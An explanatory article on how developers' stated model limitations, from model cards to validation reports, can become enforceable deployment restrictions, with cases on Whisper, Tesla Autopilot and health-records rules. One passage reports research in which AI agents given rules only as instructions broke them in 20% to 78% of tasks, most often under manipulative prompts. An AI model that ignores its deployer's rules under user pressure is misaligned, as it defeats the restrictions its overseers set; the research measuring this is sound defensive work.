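# Turning developers' stated model limitations into enforceable deployment restrictions

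## What do developers say about their models' limits?

The developer of an AI model, the organisation that builds it, usually publishes some account of what the model is for, how it did in tests and where it falls short. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, may be a hospital, a bank or an app maker. A stated limitation is any published sentence about where a model is weak, untested or unsuitable. Most of these sentences have no effect on the running system, so a deployer can ignore them and the model will still answer. Some could become deployment restrictions, which are rules that limit who may use a model, where, or for what, and that carry a consequence. Whether a limitation could become a restriction depends a good deal on how the developer words it and which document it appears in.

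### The documents

The model card is the shortest of these documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed it in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a brief record of its intended uses, the uses outside its scope, and separate test results for different groups of people. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to nutrition labels and the datasheets for electronic parts. Google's guide *Explore a model card* lists the usual contents today as a summary of the model, its usage and limitations, the hardware and software behind it, and its evaluation. The developer writes the card, mostly for technical readers, though Google's *Model Cards* also mentions companies, regulators and end users.

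Developers customarily publish a model's card when they release the model, and they may revise it later. Google has broken this custom. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a card, although Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' limitations and their appropriate and inappropriate uses. When the card appeared, Fortune quoted the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston, who said the delay and the missing test results could mean either that Google had not finished its safety testing or that it had a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

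A system card covers a released AI system as a whole, including its tests, risks and safeguards, and is much longer than a model card. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google instead publishes a short card for each model, one technical report per model family, and further reports on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is the closest to a system card among its recent publications. It runs to more than ninety pages, compared with eight for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), and has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as well as a part on monitoring and account enforcement after launch.

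Validation reports are written by people who did not build the model, often a separate team at the deployer, to establish whether the model works for one given use and where it does not. They usually write the report before the model goes into service and update it when the model or its use changes. The report is for the managers who must approve the model and, in regulated industries, the regulators who may inspect the file. Outsiders rarely see it. Because validators know how the model will be used, they can state its limits far more precisely than the developer of a general-purpose model, who has to write for every customer.

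### Four kinds of limitation

Developers list four different kinds of things as limitations, and Google's recent model cards contain all four. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), dated September 2026, is the card for a model that Google offers for running software agents at low cost. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from the next generation, to October. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced another model of that generation in November.

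A *known weakness* is something the model does badly. Google warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash can show "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations", meaning false statements that the model presents as fact. The model may also be slow, time out, or use more computation than necessary at high effort settings. Nearly every language model has these faults, and a deployer can't tell from the warning when they will occur. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a video model, is more specific. It notes that "rendering perfectly accurate text remains a challenge", so a film editor at least knows to check any text that appears in the video.

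A *boundary of testing* is a limit on what the developer's tests covered. Google says that one table of safety scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from "automated evaluations and not human evaluation or red teaming". Google did some red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output, and describes the results separately. A more important boundary appears later in the same model card, where Google says it ran the full assessment of dangerous capabilities on the preceding model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It found no meaningful new capabilities in 3.8 Flash and inferred from the older results that the newer model was also unlikely to reach any of its danger thresholds. That inference may well be right, but a reader who skims the card could mistake it for a test result.

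*Advice against a use* tells the deployer what not to do. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google writes that the model "should not be integrated into certain systems", including systems for illegal activity, for compromising security and for spreading misinformation. Google takes this list from its own policy on prohibited uses, so the advice is also a ban. Smaller developers provide examples of advice alone, where the developer thinks a use unwise but attaches no consequences to it. For instance, Liang and colleagues found medical models whose cards warned that the model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool".

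A *prohibition* forbids a use under terms that the customer has accepted. The Gemini 3 Pro model card includes one by reference: "Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applies to uses of the model". The ban itself is in that policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with Google's models.

Reaching that clause from the Gemini 3.8 Flash card takes five steps. Under "Acceptable Usage", Google refers the reader to the card of the preceding model, and it does the same in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which leads to the Gemini 3 Pro card from ten months earlier. The line in the newest card names the wrong model, 3.7 Flash, apparently left over from copying. A likely reason is the pace of publication. Google's list shows sixteen Gemini cards published or updated between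 February and early November 2026, including three for successive Flash models within about six weeks. The ban is presumably unaffected, because it reaches customers through the terms of service. But a compliance officer or a program checking the Gemini 3.8 Flash card for forbidden uses would find none.

### Describing a model and restricting its use

Statements about known weaknesses and the limits of testing describe a model, so nobody can disobey them. If someone disobeys a prohibition, the company that issued it can act. Advice is worded like a rule but isn't binding. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) classes model cards as descriptive and system cards as descriptive or advisory, and proposes a separate machine-readable document for the binding rules. Mavračić has his own format to promote, but the Gemini cards support his classification fairly well, since their only binding element is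 a reference to another document.

The *validated scope* of a model is the range of inputs, users and conditions for which there is test evidence that it works. It is often narrower than the *intended use*, the purpose for which the developer offers the model. For example, if a company tests a program for analyzing skin photographs only on adults but sells it to clinics in general, a six-year-old patient falls within the intended use but outside the validated scope.

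The validated scope of a general-purpose model is hard to define. Google calls Gemini 3.8 Flash well suited to "users, developers, and enterprises", which excludes almost no one. Its evidence consists of safety tests and benchmarks in coding, knowledge work, scientific reasoning and a few other areas. In the safety tests, the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor across multiple languages. The model card omits the names of those languages and the predecessor's failure rate. A deployer with customers in Lisbon therefore cannot tell whether the model got worse in Portuguese, or how often it fails in that language. Google Cloud warns in its documentation that a model may be overconfident or misread the context in "edge cases", situations that its training data represents poorly. This implies that the scope has limits, but Google Cloud does not specify where they are.

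A *runtime check* is a test that software applies to a request, an output or recent performance while the system is in use. Some stated limitations are almost runtime checks already. NVIDIA states on its page for Gemma 4, Google's downloadable model, that the model supports video inputs of up to 60 seconds at one frame per second. A few lines of code can measure a clip and reject it if it is too long. Code can also enforce the Gemini cards' input limit of about one million tokens (the word fragments in which language models count text). Nobody can write a comparable check for "hallucinations", because the software would have to identify which statements are false.

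### How often developers state limits, and how precisely

The largest study of this question, by Liang and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. It examined Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish a model, as it stood in October 2022. Fewer than half of the platform's 74,970 models had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search of the cards found a section on training in 74.3%, on evaluation in 15.4%, and on limitations in 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. Over the study period, the share of cards with a limitations section fell, while the share with a training section rose.

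Developers mostly used their limitations sections for description. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by theme and found limits of the training data in 30.1% of the sections and limits of the model itself, such as a maximum input length or inherited bias, in 27.2%. Disclaimers, which include advice against a use, appeared in 11.6%. Multiplying that by the share of cards with a limitations section gives about 2% of all cards. The same calculation gives roughly 35% for the top 100, so developers with many users were much more likely to warn them. A few warnings appeared elsewhere in the cards. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% covered misuse or out-of-scope uses.

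In evaluation sections, developers tended to report one score for a whole test set. Liang and colleagues point out that such a score can hide systematic errors in a subgroup. This matters more for restrictions than the missing warnings do, because a reader who has only the overall score cannot work out where the model stops being reliable. The time required does not seem to be the main obstacle to fuller cards. For an experiment, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Hugging Face's user study found that people had most difficulty with the sections on limitations and uses, which suggests that developers often do not know what to put there.

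Newer studies cover far fewer cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025) examines 100 from Hugging Face. Over 90% had information on architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, and roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, though the text inconsistently lists that figure among those under 50%. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. These results don't show a rise from 17% to 60% in three years, because the two studies measured different items and their samples can hardly be alike. Nine in ten cards in the newer sample report evaluation metrics, whereas only 15% of the earlier population had an evaluation section. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) uses ten cards, five drawn from those that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending in early 2025. That sample is suitable for close reading but too small and selective to estimate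 rates.

The large developers all publish something, so precision is the more telling measure, and the Gemini cards are often imprecise. Of the six cards that lead from 3.8 Flash back to 3 Pro, only the oldest sets out acceptable use itself. The September 2026 card describes hallucinations in the same words as the November 2025 card. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card says the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in "some domains" and only to January 2025 in others, but it doesn't list which domains are which. A deployer who wanted to block questions about recent events in the domains with the earlier cutoff could not tell from the card which domains those are.

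### What a sentence needs before it can restrict anything

An enforceable restriction needs a condition that someone can observe, a party with the power to act on it, and a consequence.

The condition has to be something the software or a supervisor can detect, such as the length of a file, the language of a request or the age in a patient's record. The warning about clinical diagnosis does not meet this requirement as written, because a program receives a photograph and a question about it but cannot detect whether a doctor will rely on the answer. A hospital could substitute a detectable condition, such as whether a request comes from its patient record system, but this would block some harmless requests.

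Who can enforce a limit depends on where the model runs. Google runs Gemini on its own servers and can refuse a request or close an account. Once someone has downloaded Gemma 4, only the deployer can stop a given use, whatever is in the model card. Even for models it hosts, Google Cloud holds customers responsible for following its policies and tells them to choose confidence thresholds that suit their business.

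Of the parts of an enforceable restriction, developers most often leave out the consequence of breaking the limit, even when the statement is otherwise ready for use. The consequence may be a refusal, the transfer of the case to a person, a suspended account or a contractual penalty. Any deployer can check a video against NVIDIA's 60-second limit and act on the result, but still has to decide whether the system rejects a 61-second clip, cuts off the last second or processes the whole clip anyway.

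## What happens when a limit is only written down?

OpenAI, Tesla and the companies that make American health records software have all published limits that had little effect on how people used their products. OpenAI could not control copies of its model that others had downloaded. Tesla could have made the car enforce the limit and chose not to. For health records, the regulator concluded that hardly anyone read the information, though its evidence for that was thin.

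### Whisper in medical transcription

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, as a free download in September 2022. In the model card, it recommended against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where a wrong transcript could have serious results. It explained that Whisper, which had learned from 680,000 hours of audio and loosely matching text from the internet, might output words that nobody had spoken. It also said developers should test the model thoroughly in their own setting before deploying it.

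This is more specific than most of the warnings in the Gemini cards, but it is only advice, and it leaves room for argument about what counts as high-risk. OpenAI did not mention medicine. A company that transcribes consultations could say that it doesn't use the transcript to make decisions, because a doctor reads the draft note and remains responsible for it.

Companies did build medical products on Whisper. Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians in about 40 health systems used a tool made by Nabla, and that the tool had handled an estimated seven million medical visits. Nabla had trained Whisper further on medical language, and told the reporters it knew that Whisper invented text and was working on the problem. Doctors could correct the draft notes, but Nabla deleted the recordings, citing data safety, so doctors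 could check the notes only against their own memory.

*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, provides the best measurement of the fault. In 2023 the researchers ran Whisper on 13,140 short audio segments from interviews with people who have the language disorder aphasia and with a comparison group. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or false details about a person. When one speaker described a boy and an umbrella, the transcript included a knife and several killings. Another transcript mentioned "hyperactivated antibiotics", which do not exist. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group, and were more common where people paused for longer.

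Other users gave Burke and Schellmann much higher figures, including one developer who had found inventions in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. The two results are closer than they look, because a long recording contains many segments. If each segment independently carries a 1.4% risk, the chance of at least one invention in a recording of 100 segments is 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. Neither figure is for Nabla's adapted version, though, and the Associated Press did not identify any patient injured by an invented sentence. The reporting does show that Whisper was widely used in medicine while doctors had no recording to check its transcripts against.

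OpenAI's power to intervene depended on where the model ran, as Google's did with Gemini and Gemma. Its spokesperson told The Verge that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers who used Whisper through its servers from using it for certain high-stakes decision-making. For the downloadable version, which OpenAI had published under an open licence that permits any use, the spokesperson could point only to the recommendations in the model card. Nabla and the hospitals could have stopped using Whisper, but they wanted the product, and OpenAI's advice did not oblige them to stop.

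OpenAI's advice, like the medical models' warning about clinical diagnosis, described nothing that a runtime check could detect. The fault behind the advice is easier to detect. Whisper's published code estimates the probability that a stretch of audio contains no speech, and skips the stretch if that probability is high and the model assigns low confidence to its transcription. A deployer can also cut out the silences before transcription. So a check for some of the danger was available, and the main problem was that nobody had both the power and the obligation to require it.

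In March 2025, OpenAI released newer transcription models, which run on its own servers. It said that a December 2025 version produced about 90% fewer hallucinations (invented text) than the second version of Whisper in an internal test with background noise and silence. People outside OpenAI can also repair the downloadable model. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Yingzhi Wang and colleagues traced over 75% of its hallucinations on recordings without speech to three of the twenty attention heads in the part of the network that produces text. They retrained those three, which cut such hallucinations by more than 80% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. Copies already in use improve only if the deployer replaces them.

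### Autopilot on roads it was not meant for

Tesla had the control that OpenAI lacked. It could update its cars over the internet after selling them, and the cars could detect roughly what kind of road they were on.

Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, combined cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. This is Level 2 on SAE International's scale of driving automation. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that it intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of crossings, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

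Engineers call the conditions they design a driving system for its *operational design domain*. SAE's definition covers geography, weather, time of day, and road and traffic features that must be present or absent. A design domain resembles a model's validated scope, but it includes all the conditions the engineers designed for, and they may have tested only some of them. For Autosteer, the absence of crossing traffic was an important condition.

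In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to yield and that Brown had relied too heavily on the automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance. The board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards restricting such systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". It also recommended that the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), find a way to verify that carmakers had done so.

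The NTSB can only make recommendations. The other five carmakers replied to it, but Tesla had not by early 2020. Meanwhile, in March 2019, a second Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway, in Delray Beach, killing the Tesla's driver, Jeremy Banner. Tesla told the investigators that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

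Tesla's position has some merit, because a driver can see roadworks that are missing from a map and is legally responsible for the car anyway. It would be more convincing if drivers supervised the system as closely as the manual required, but the NTSB pointed out that they often did not. The software could also detect the condition. According to Tesla's own manual, Autosteer could cap the car's speed at five miles per hour over the limit on residential roads, roads without a center divider and roads where access was not limited, so the car was already classifying roads, if imperfectly, and acting on the result. The NTSB wanted the system to refuse to operate under that condition, not just limit the car's speed.

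In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall, which consisted of a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was in use outside controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not confine Autosteer to those highways. After further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

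In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a crash from 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot along a two-lane road near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through the junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on such a road. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

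The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge, Beth Bloom, declined to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Whatever the result of the appeal, the verdict is limited evidence about road restrictions. The plaintiffs also attacked Tesla's marketing and its monitoring of drivers, and the jury did not have to say which argument persuaded it. Benavides might also still have died if Autopilot had refused to engage, since McGee could have dropped his phone while steering by himself. Still, a sentence in the manual did not stop the jury from finding Tesla partly at fault, even though McGee admitted he was not watching the road.

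General Motors took the other approach with Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, which works only on roads the company has mapped in detail. The car enforces this limit by comparing its position with the map. If the road is not on the map, the driver cannot switch the system on, and where the mapped stretch ends, the car alerts the driver to take over. General Motors started with about 130,000 miles of divided highway in the United States and Canada and has since extended the map to other kinds of road.

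Such a lock requires someone to keep the map up to date, and drivers lose the function on many roads where it would have worked. It also doesn't prevent failures inside the permitted area. Ford likewise restricts its BlueCruise system to mapped highways, yet in February and March 2024 Fords using it struck stationary vehicles on interstates in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. It is hard to measure how much safety the map adds, because Super Cruise and BlueCruise also track the driver's eyes with a camera. But the lock is feasible, since another carmaker was already selling cars with one when Tesla's limit was only written down.

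### Source attributes in health records software

American regulators tried to solve a different problem. Hospitals often knew little about the predictive tools in their records software, which might warn that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimate the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. The responsible agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) in the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies records software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programs.

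ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalized in January 2024, made something like a model card a condition of certification. From January 2025, certified software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the developer supplied with it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its validation and its known risks. One group of attributes covered the tasks, situations and populations for which the developer advised against using the tool (cautioned out-of-scope use). Developers also had to carry out "intervention risk management", a process for finding and reducing possible harms from the tools.

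The rule required only that stated limitations be displayed. If a developer stated that its sepsis alert was unsuitable for children, the software did not have to withhold the alert when the patient was a child. The limit took effect only if a clinician or administrator read the statement and acted on it.

ONC proposed to abolish both requirements in December 2025, in a deregulation package called HTI-5. The reason was partly political, as a presidential order of January 2025 had told agencies to review measures that stemmed from the previous administration's AI policy. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) also cited reports from developers that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, and that it knew of no hospital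 that had dropped a deficient algorithm because of them. When it wrote HTI-1, ONC had estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now concluded that the benefits were not appearing and that its assumption about the value of the information had been wrong.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The attributes had been available for less than a year, which is little time for a hospital to buy, test or replace a tool and for a researcher to publish the result. The report about clinicians came from the developers' trade body, whose members bore the cost of compliance. ONC cited no count of how often users opened the attributes, although the developers could presumably have produced one. The lack of public evidence could mean that nobody read the attributes, or that nobody checked whether anyone did.

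The developers had a better argument when they objected that it was unfair for ONC to impose strict requirements on certified records software while many other technology companies sold similar tools to hospitals without having to meet them. ONC conceded that it lacked the legal power to treat all such products alike. This is a defect in HTI-1, but it is at least as good a reason to extend the duty to those companies as to abolish it.

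Critics replied that ONC had considered the wrong readers. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, Michael Craige argued that the attributes mainly served purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed a common standard for comparing vendors and auditing tools in use. Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, wrote this before ONC had made its decision. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the subject opposed the removal, and that some made the same point about readers.

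The argument is plausible, because a committee that approves a tool once can protect every later patient, while a nurse on a night shift is unlikely to study training data. But ONC's statement about the missing evidence also covered administrators, and the critics gave no count of committee readers either.

The California Department of Justice (2026) came closest to offering evidence. Its comment on the proposal drew on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that it had opened in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and they generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This evidence shows that hospitals wanted the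 information, but not that they used it once they had it, and the inquiry began more than two years before the attributes were available. The department argued that ONC should improve the attributes if hospitals found them hard to use.

ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and it was more cautious overall than the proposal. By the California Department of Justice's count, the proposal marked 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria for removal. ONC ultimately cut 14 and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). But it kept the proposed cuts to the requirements for predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC removed the display of source attributes, the risk management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date. The $1.55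 billion is the estimated saving from the entire rule.

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. Many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review, which depends on a product's intended use. In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it aims to run the program in the "least burdensome manner" that supports the administration's goals. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body that had complained about the attributes, said it was still studying the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

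The requirements have not ended yet. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's auditors. After that, a hospital that wants the attributes has to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends this, with a new set for every model update. Large hospitals may manage it, but the California findings suggest that others will struggle, since the hospitals there already bought these tools by contract and still reported that vendors told them little.

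The case for abolishing risk management was weaker than the case against the attributes. Labels only help if people read them, so a lack of readers is a fair objection to the attributes. Risk management put the work on the developer, who can change the tool, so it could have protected patients even if no clinician ever opened the file. Only ONC's arguments about cost, fairness and innovation apply to risk management.

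Craige suggested keeping the attributes but making them machine-readable, with a version number for each change and a standard interface for other software to fetch them. He meant this to help committees and accreditors monitor the tools continuously. It would also have let a records system check the age in a patient's file against a tool's out-of-scope populations before displaying a score. HTI-1 had not required the machine-readable format or this check.

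## How is a written limit turned into a rule that software can check?

To check a patient's age against a tool's out-of-scope populations, a records system would need a machine-readable copy of the developer's sentence. Someone would also have to decide where the system gets the age, what it does when the age is missing, and whether it shows a warning or withholds the score when the patient is out of scope.

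### From a sentence to a rule

In an invented example, a hospital uses a score that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge. The score uses 20 laboratory values and other data. Its validation report contains this passage: "We validated the score on adults aged 18 to 89. We did not test it on maternity admissions. It was less accurate when over 20% of laboratory values were missing."

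The hospital first separates the three claims. Each needs its own rule because the evidence behind them differs. Nobody knows how the score performs on children or maternity patients, but the validators found that it performs worse when many laboratory values are missing.

Each claim then has to be tied to something the software can observe. Age is simple, but "maternity admission" could mean a ward, a diagnosis code or that the patient is pregnant, and the hospital settles on the admission type that staff enter at reception. "Missing" could cover a blood test that nobody ordered, a result that is not back yet, or a week-old result. The hospital has to use the validators' definition of "missing", or the 20% figure will refer to something the validators did not measure.

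The software calculates age from the date of birth in the patient registry. Admission type comes from the admission record, and laboratory results come from the laboratory system at the moment the score runs. These sources can contain errors. If reception staff enter 1 January 1900 as the date of birth for an unconscious patient without papers, the software will calculate an age of over 120.

The report supplies the thresholds. "Over 20%" means four missing values out of 20 are acceptable and five are not. Accuracy is unlikely to drop suddenly at the fifth value, so a cautious hospital might set a lower limit, but it has no evidence to support a higher one.

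The hospital can set the rule's action to allow the score, show it with a warning, block it, or escalate the case to a person. It blocks the score for kinds of patients the model was not tested on, because a clinician could not tell how far to trust it. If laboratory values are missing, it shows the score with a warning, because a less accurate score may still be useful. If the age or admission type is blank, it sends the case to a discharge coordinator, who can look up the missing information.

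The rules also need an owner with the authority to change them and the duty to answer complaints, in this case the head of clinical informatics. The rules need an expiry date too, because the evidence concerns one version of the score and patients from a particular period. The hospital stops using the score on that date, because if only the rules lapsed, the restriction would disappear without anyone noticing. The software also logs every result. If the log shows that a third of patients trigger a warning, the owner can expect staff to stop reading the warning.

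```
Rules for:  readmission score, version 3.2
Owner:      head of clinical informatics
Expires:    30 June 2027, or when the score's version changes

if the rules have expired                -> BLOCK, notify owner
else if age or admission type is blank   -> ESCALATE to coordinator
else if age < 18 or age > 89             -> BLOCK "untested at this age"
else if admission type = maternity       -> BLOCK "untested in maternity"
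else if missing labs / 20 > 0.20         -> WARN  "less accurate"
else                                     -> ALLOW

Always log: time, patient, values read, rule applied, action
```

A 67-year-old man with heart failure is missing two of 20 laboratory values, or 10%. No restriction applies, so his doctor sees the score. A 31-year-old woman on the maternity ward is missing only one value, but the fourth test blocks her score. A 74-year-old woman recovering from surgery is missing six values, or 30%, so her score appears with a warning.

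How well the rules work depends on the quantities they check. If reception records a pregnant woman with pneumonia as a general medical admission, she gets a score without a warning. The validators' sentence does not make clear whether she belongs to the group they left out, so the hospital would have to ask them. An "allow" result also does not mean that the score is right, because a patient may be unusual in ways that nobody wrote down and that only statistical methods could detect.

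Some written limits have to be reworded before anyone can code them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted 126 written requirements for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The requirements covered customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records. The researchers judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with a simple check. The requirements it could not enforce involved tone, invented facts, some fixed procedures, or common sense.

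One rule told an agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check that, but a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble" will get nothing. The 74% figure is probably too high for model cards, because the researchers looked for requirements precise enough to analyze, which 85% of 80 safety and security tests for agents lacked, and had a language model write the medical policy.

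### Where the check runs

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can build the check into the interface that receives customers' requests. The check can use only the data the customer sends. It could reject a request to score a 12-year-old if age is one of the score's inputs, but it could not recognize a maternity admission unless the hospital also sent the admission type. Only the developer can switch the check off, so it applies even to customers who don't want it.

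A deployer can run the check in a gateway, a program that requests must pass through before reaching a model or tool. The hospital's gateway can look up the patient's record and the job title of the person asking. In March 2026, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced such a gateway from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for the calls that agents make to tools. According to AWS, it blocks every call unless a written rule permits it. In June, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced additional checks for harmful content and exposed personal data.

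The deployer's administrators can rewrite or remove these rules. The rules also apply only to traffic that passes through the gateway, so a department that connects its own program directly to a tool bypasses them.

The deployer can also write the limit into a language model's instructions. The model can then use the whole conversation, including a remark that the patient is pregnant, which may not be in any data field. But whoever edits the instructions can delete the limit, a user may be able to persuade the model to ignore it, and the model may fail to follow it even without such pressure. When Hong and colleagues gave agents their rules only as instructions, in 20% to 78% of tasks the agents broke rules that code could have enforced. The highest rate came from prompts designed to manipulate the agent. In customer service, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the violation rate from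 52% to 20%.

Later models may well do better, but a low failure rate can't show that a particular violation will never happen. A check in code can rule that violation out if the code is correct and nobody bypasses it. Hong and colleagues found that agents completed at least as many tasks with such checks as without them, and sometimes more. One likely reason is that a blocked agent learned what was wrong and could try something else.

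### Limits that a program can read

The hospital had to translate the limits by hand because they were written as sentences. A software inventory lists a product's components so that buyers can check for license problems and security flaws. Two inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models and at least provide a fixed place to record their limits.

SPDX's *limitation* page defines the field as free-form text, with no guarantee that the list of limits is complete. In an earlier version of the format, documented in nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, the field is optional and can appear only once, so developers have to put all of a model's limits in one block of text. CycloneDX allows a list, but the example in its *AI models and model cards*, for an invented speech model, includes a sentence that a program can find but can't act on: "Model performance degrades significantly with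 non-English languages."

Another part of the CycloneDX example is closer to usable. It gives an error rate of 3.2%, with a confidence interval of 3.0% to 3.5%, for the part of the data labelled "General English". A gateway could compare a request's language with that label. But the label is also free text, so another developer might write "en-US" or "native speakers".

Developers seldom put a model's limitations in writing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The field for technical limitations had content in 16.7% of the inventories, about the same as the share of model cards with a limitations section in 2022. The field for intended use was empty in every inventory, probably because of the tool that extracted the information,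 since many developers describe uses in their model cards. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text, so counting filled fields can be very misleading.

When a model's limits are numbers from the start, a program can record them automatically. *PAC Studio Machine Learning* (Dang, Heiniger-Schell and Lupascu, 2026) describes software for experiments in which radioactive atoms inside a solid reveal the electric and magnetic fields around them. A machine learning model suggests starting values for the analysis. The user trains it on simulated measurements and chooses their ranges, such as an electric frequency between 20 and 180 megahertz. The program saves these ranges in a structured file and in the model card.

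When the user analyzes a real measurement, the program can compare the current settings with the card and warn, for example, that the user has requested a type of interaction the model wasn't trained on or more distinct atomic sites than it covers. The user can still proceed, although Dang and colleagues advise retraining the model or validating the result independently. If an older model lacks a full card, the program reconstructs what it can and marks the result as unverified.

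Dang and colleagues do not report how often the warnings appear, whether they are correct or whether anyone acts on them. The check also concerns the user's settings more than the sample, so a material with a true frequency of 250 megahertz could pass if the settings looked ordinary. The method suits simulated data especially well because the user sets the ranges before any data exist. A hospital can calculate the range of ages in its records afterwards, but it can't tell from that range which other patient characteristics matter.

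For most cards, no code enforces the written limits. *PhenoBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that analyze health data, states that the accepted inputs on its cards "remain narrative rather than code-enforced". Some of its limits would be easy to code because they depend on values a program can read, such as the sampling rate. The paper notes that a recording sampled ten times a second preserves the pulse rate but loses the shape of each pulse wave.

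### Policy Cards

The inventory formats describe a model but leave the deployer to work out what rules should follow from the description. Mavračić designed Policy Cards to include those rules. A Policy Card is a structured file for one deployed system, such as a bank's payment agent. Its schema, the template for its required fields, has ten mandatory sections. They cover the card's own details, the scope of the deployment, the policies that apply, the rules for actions, further duties, monitoring, performance targets, changes to the card, links to standards such as the EU's AI Act, and references.

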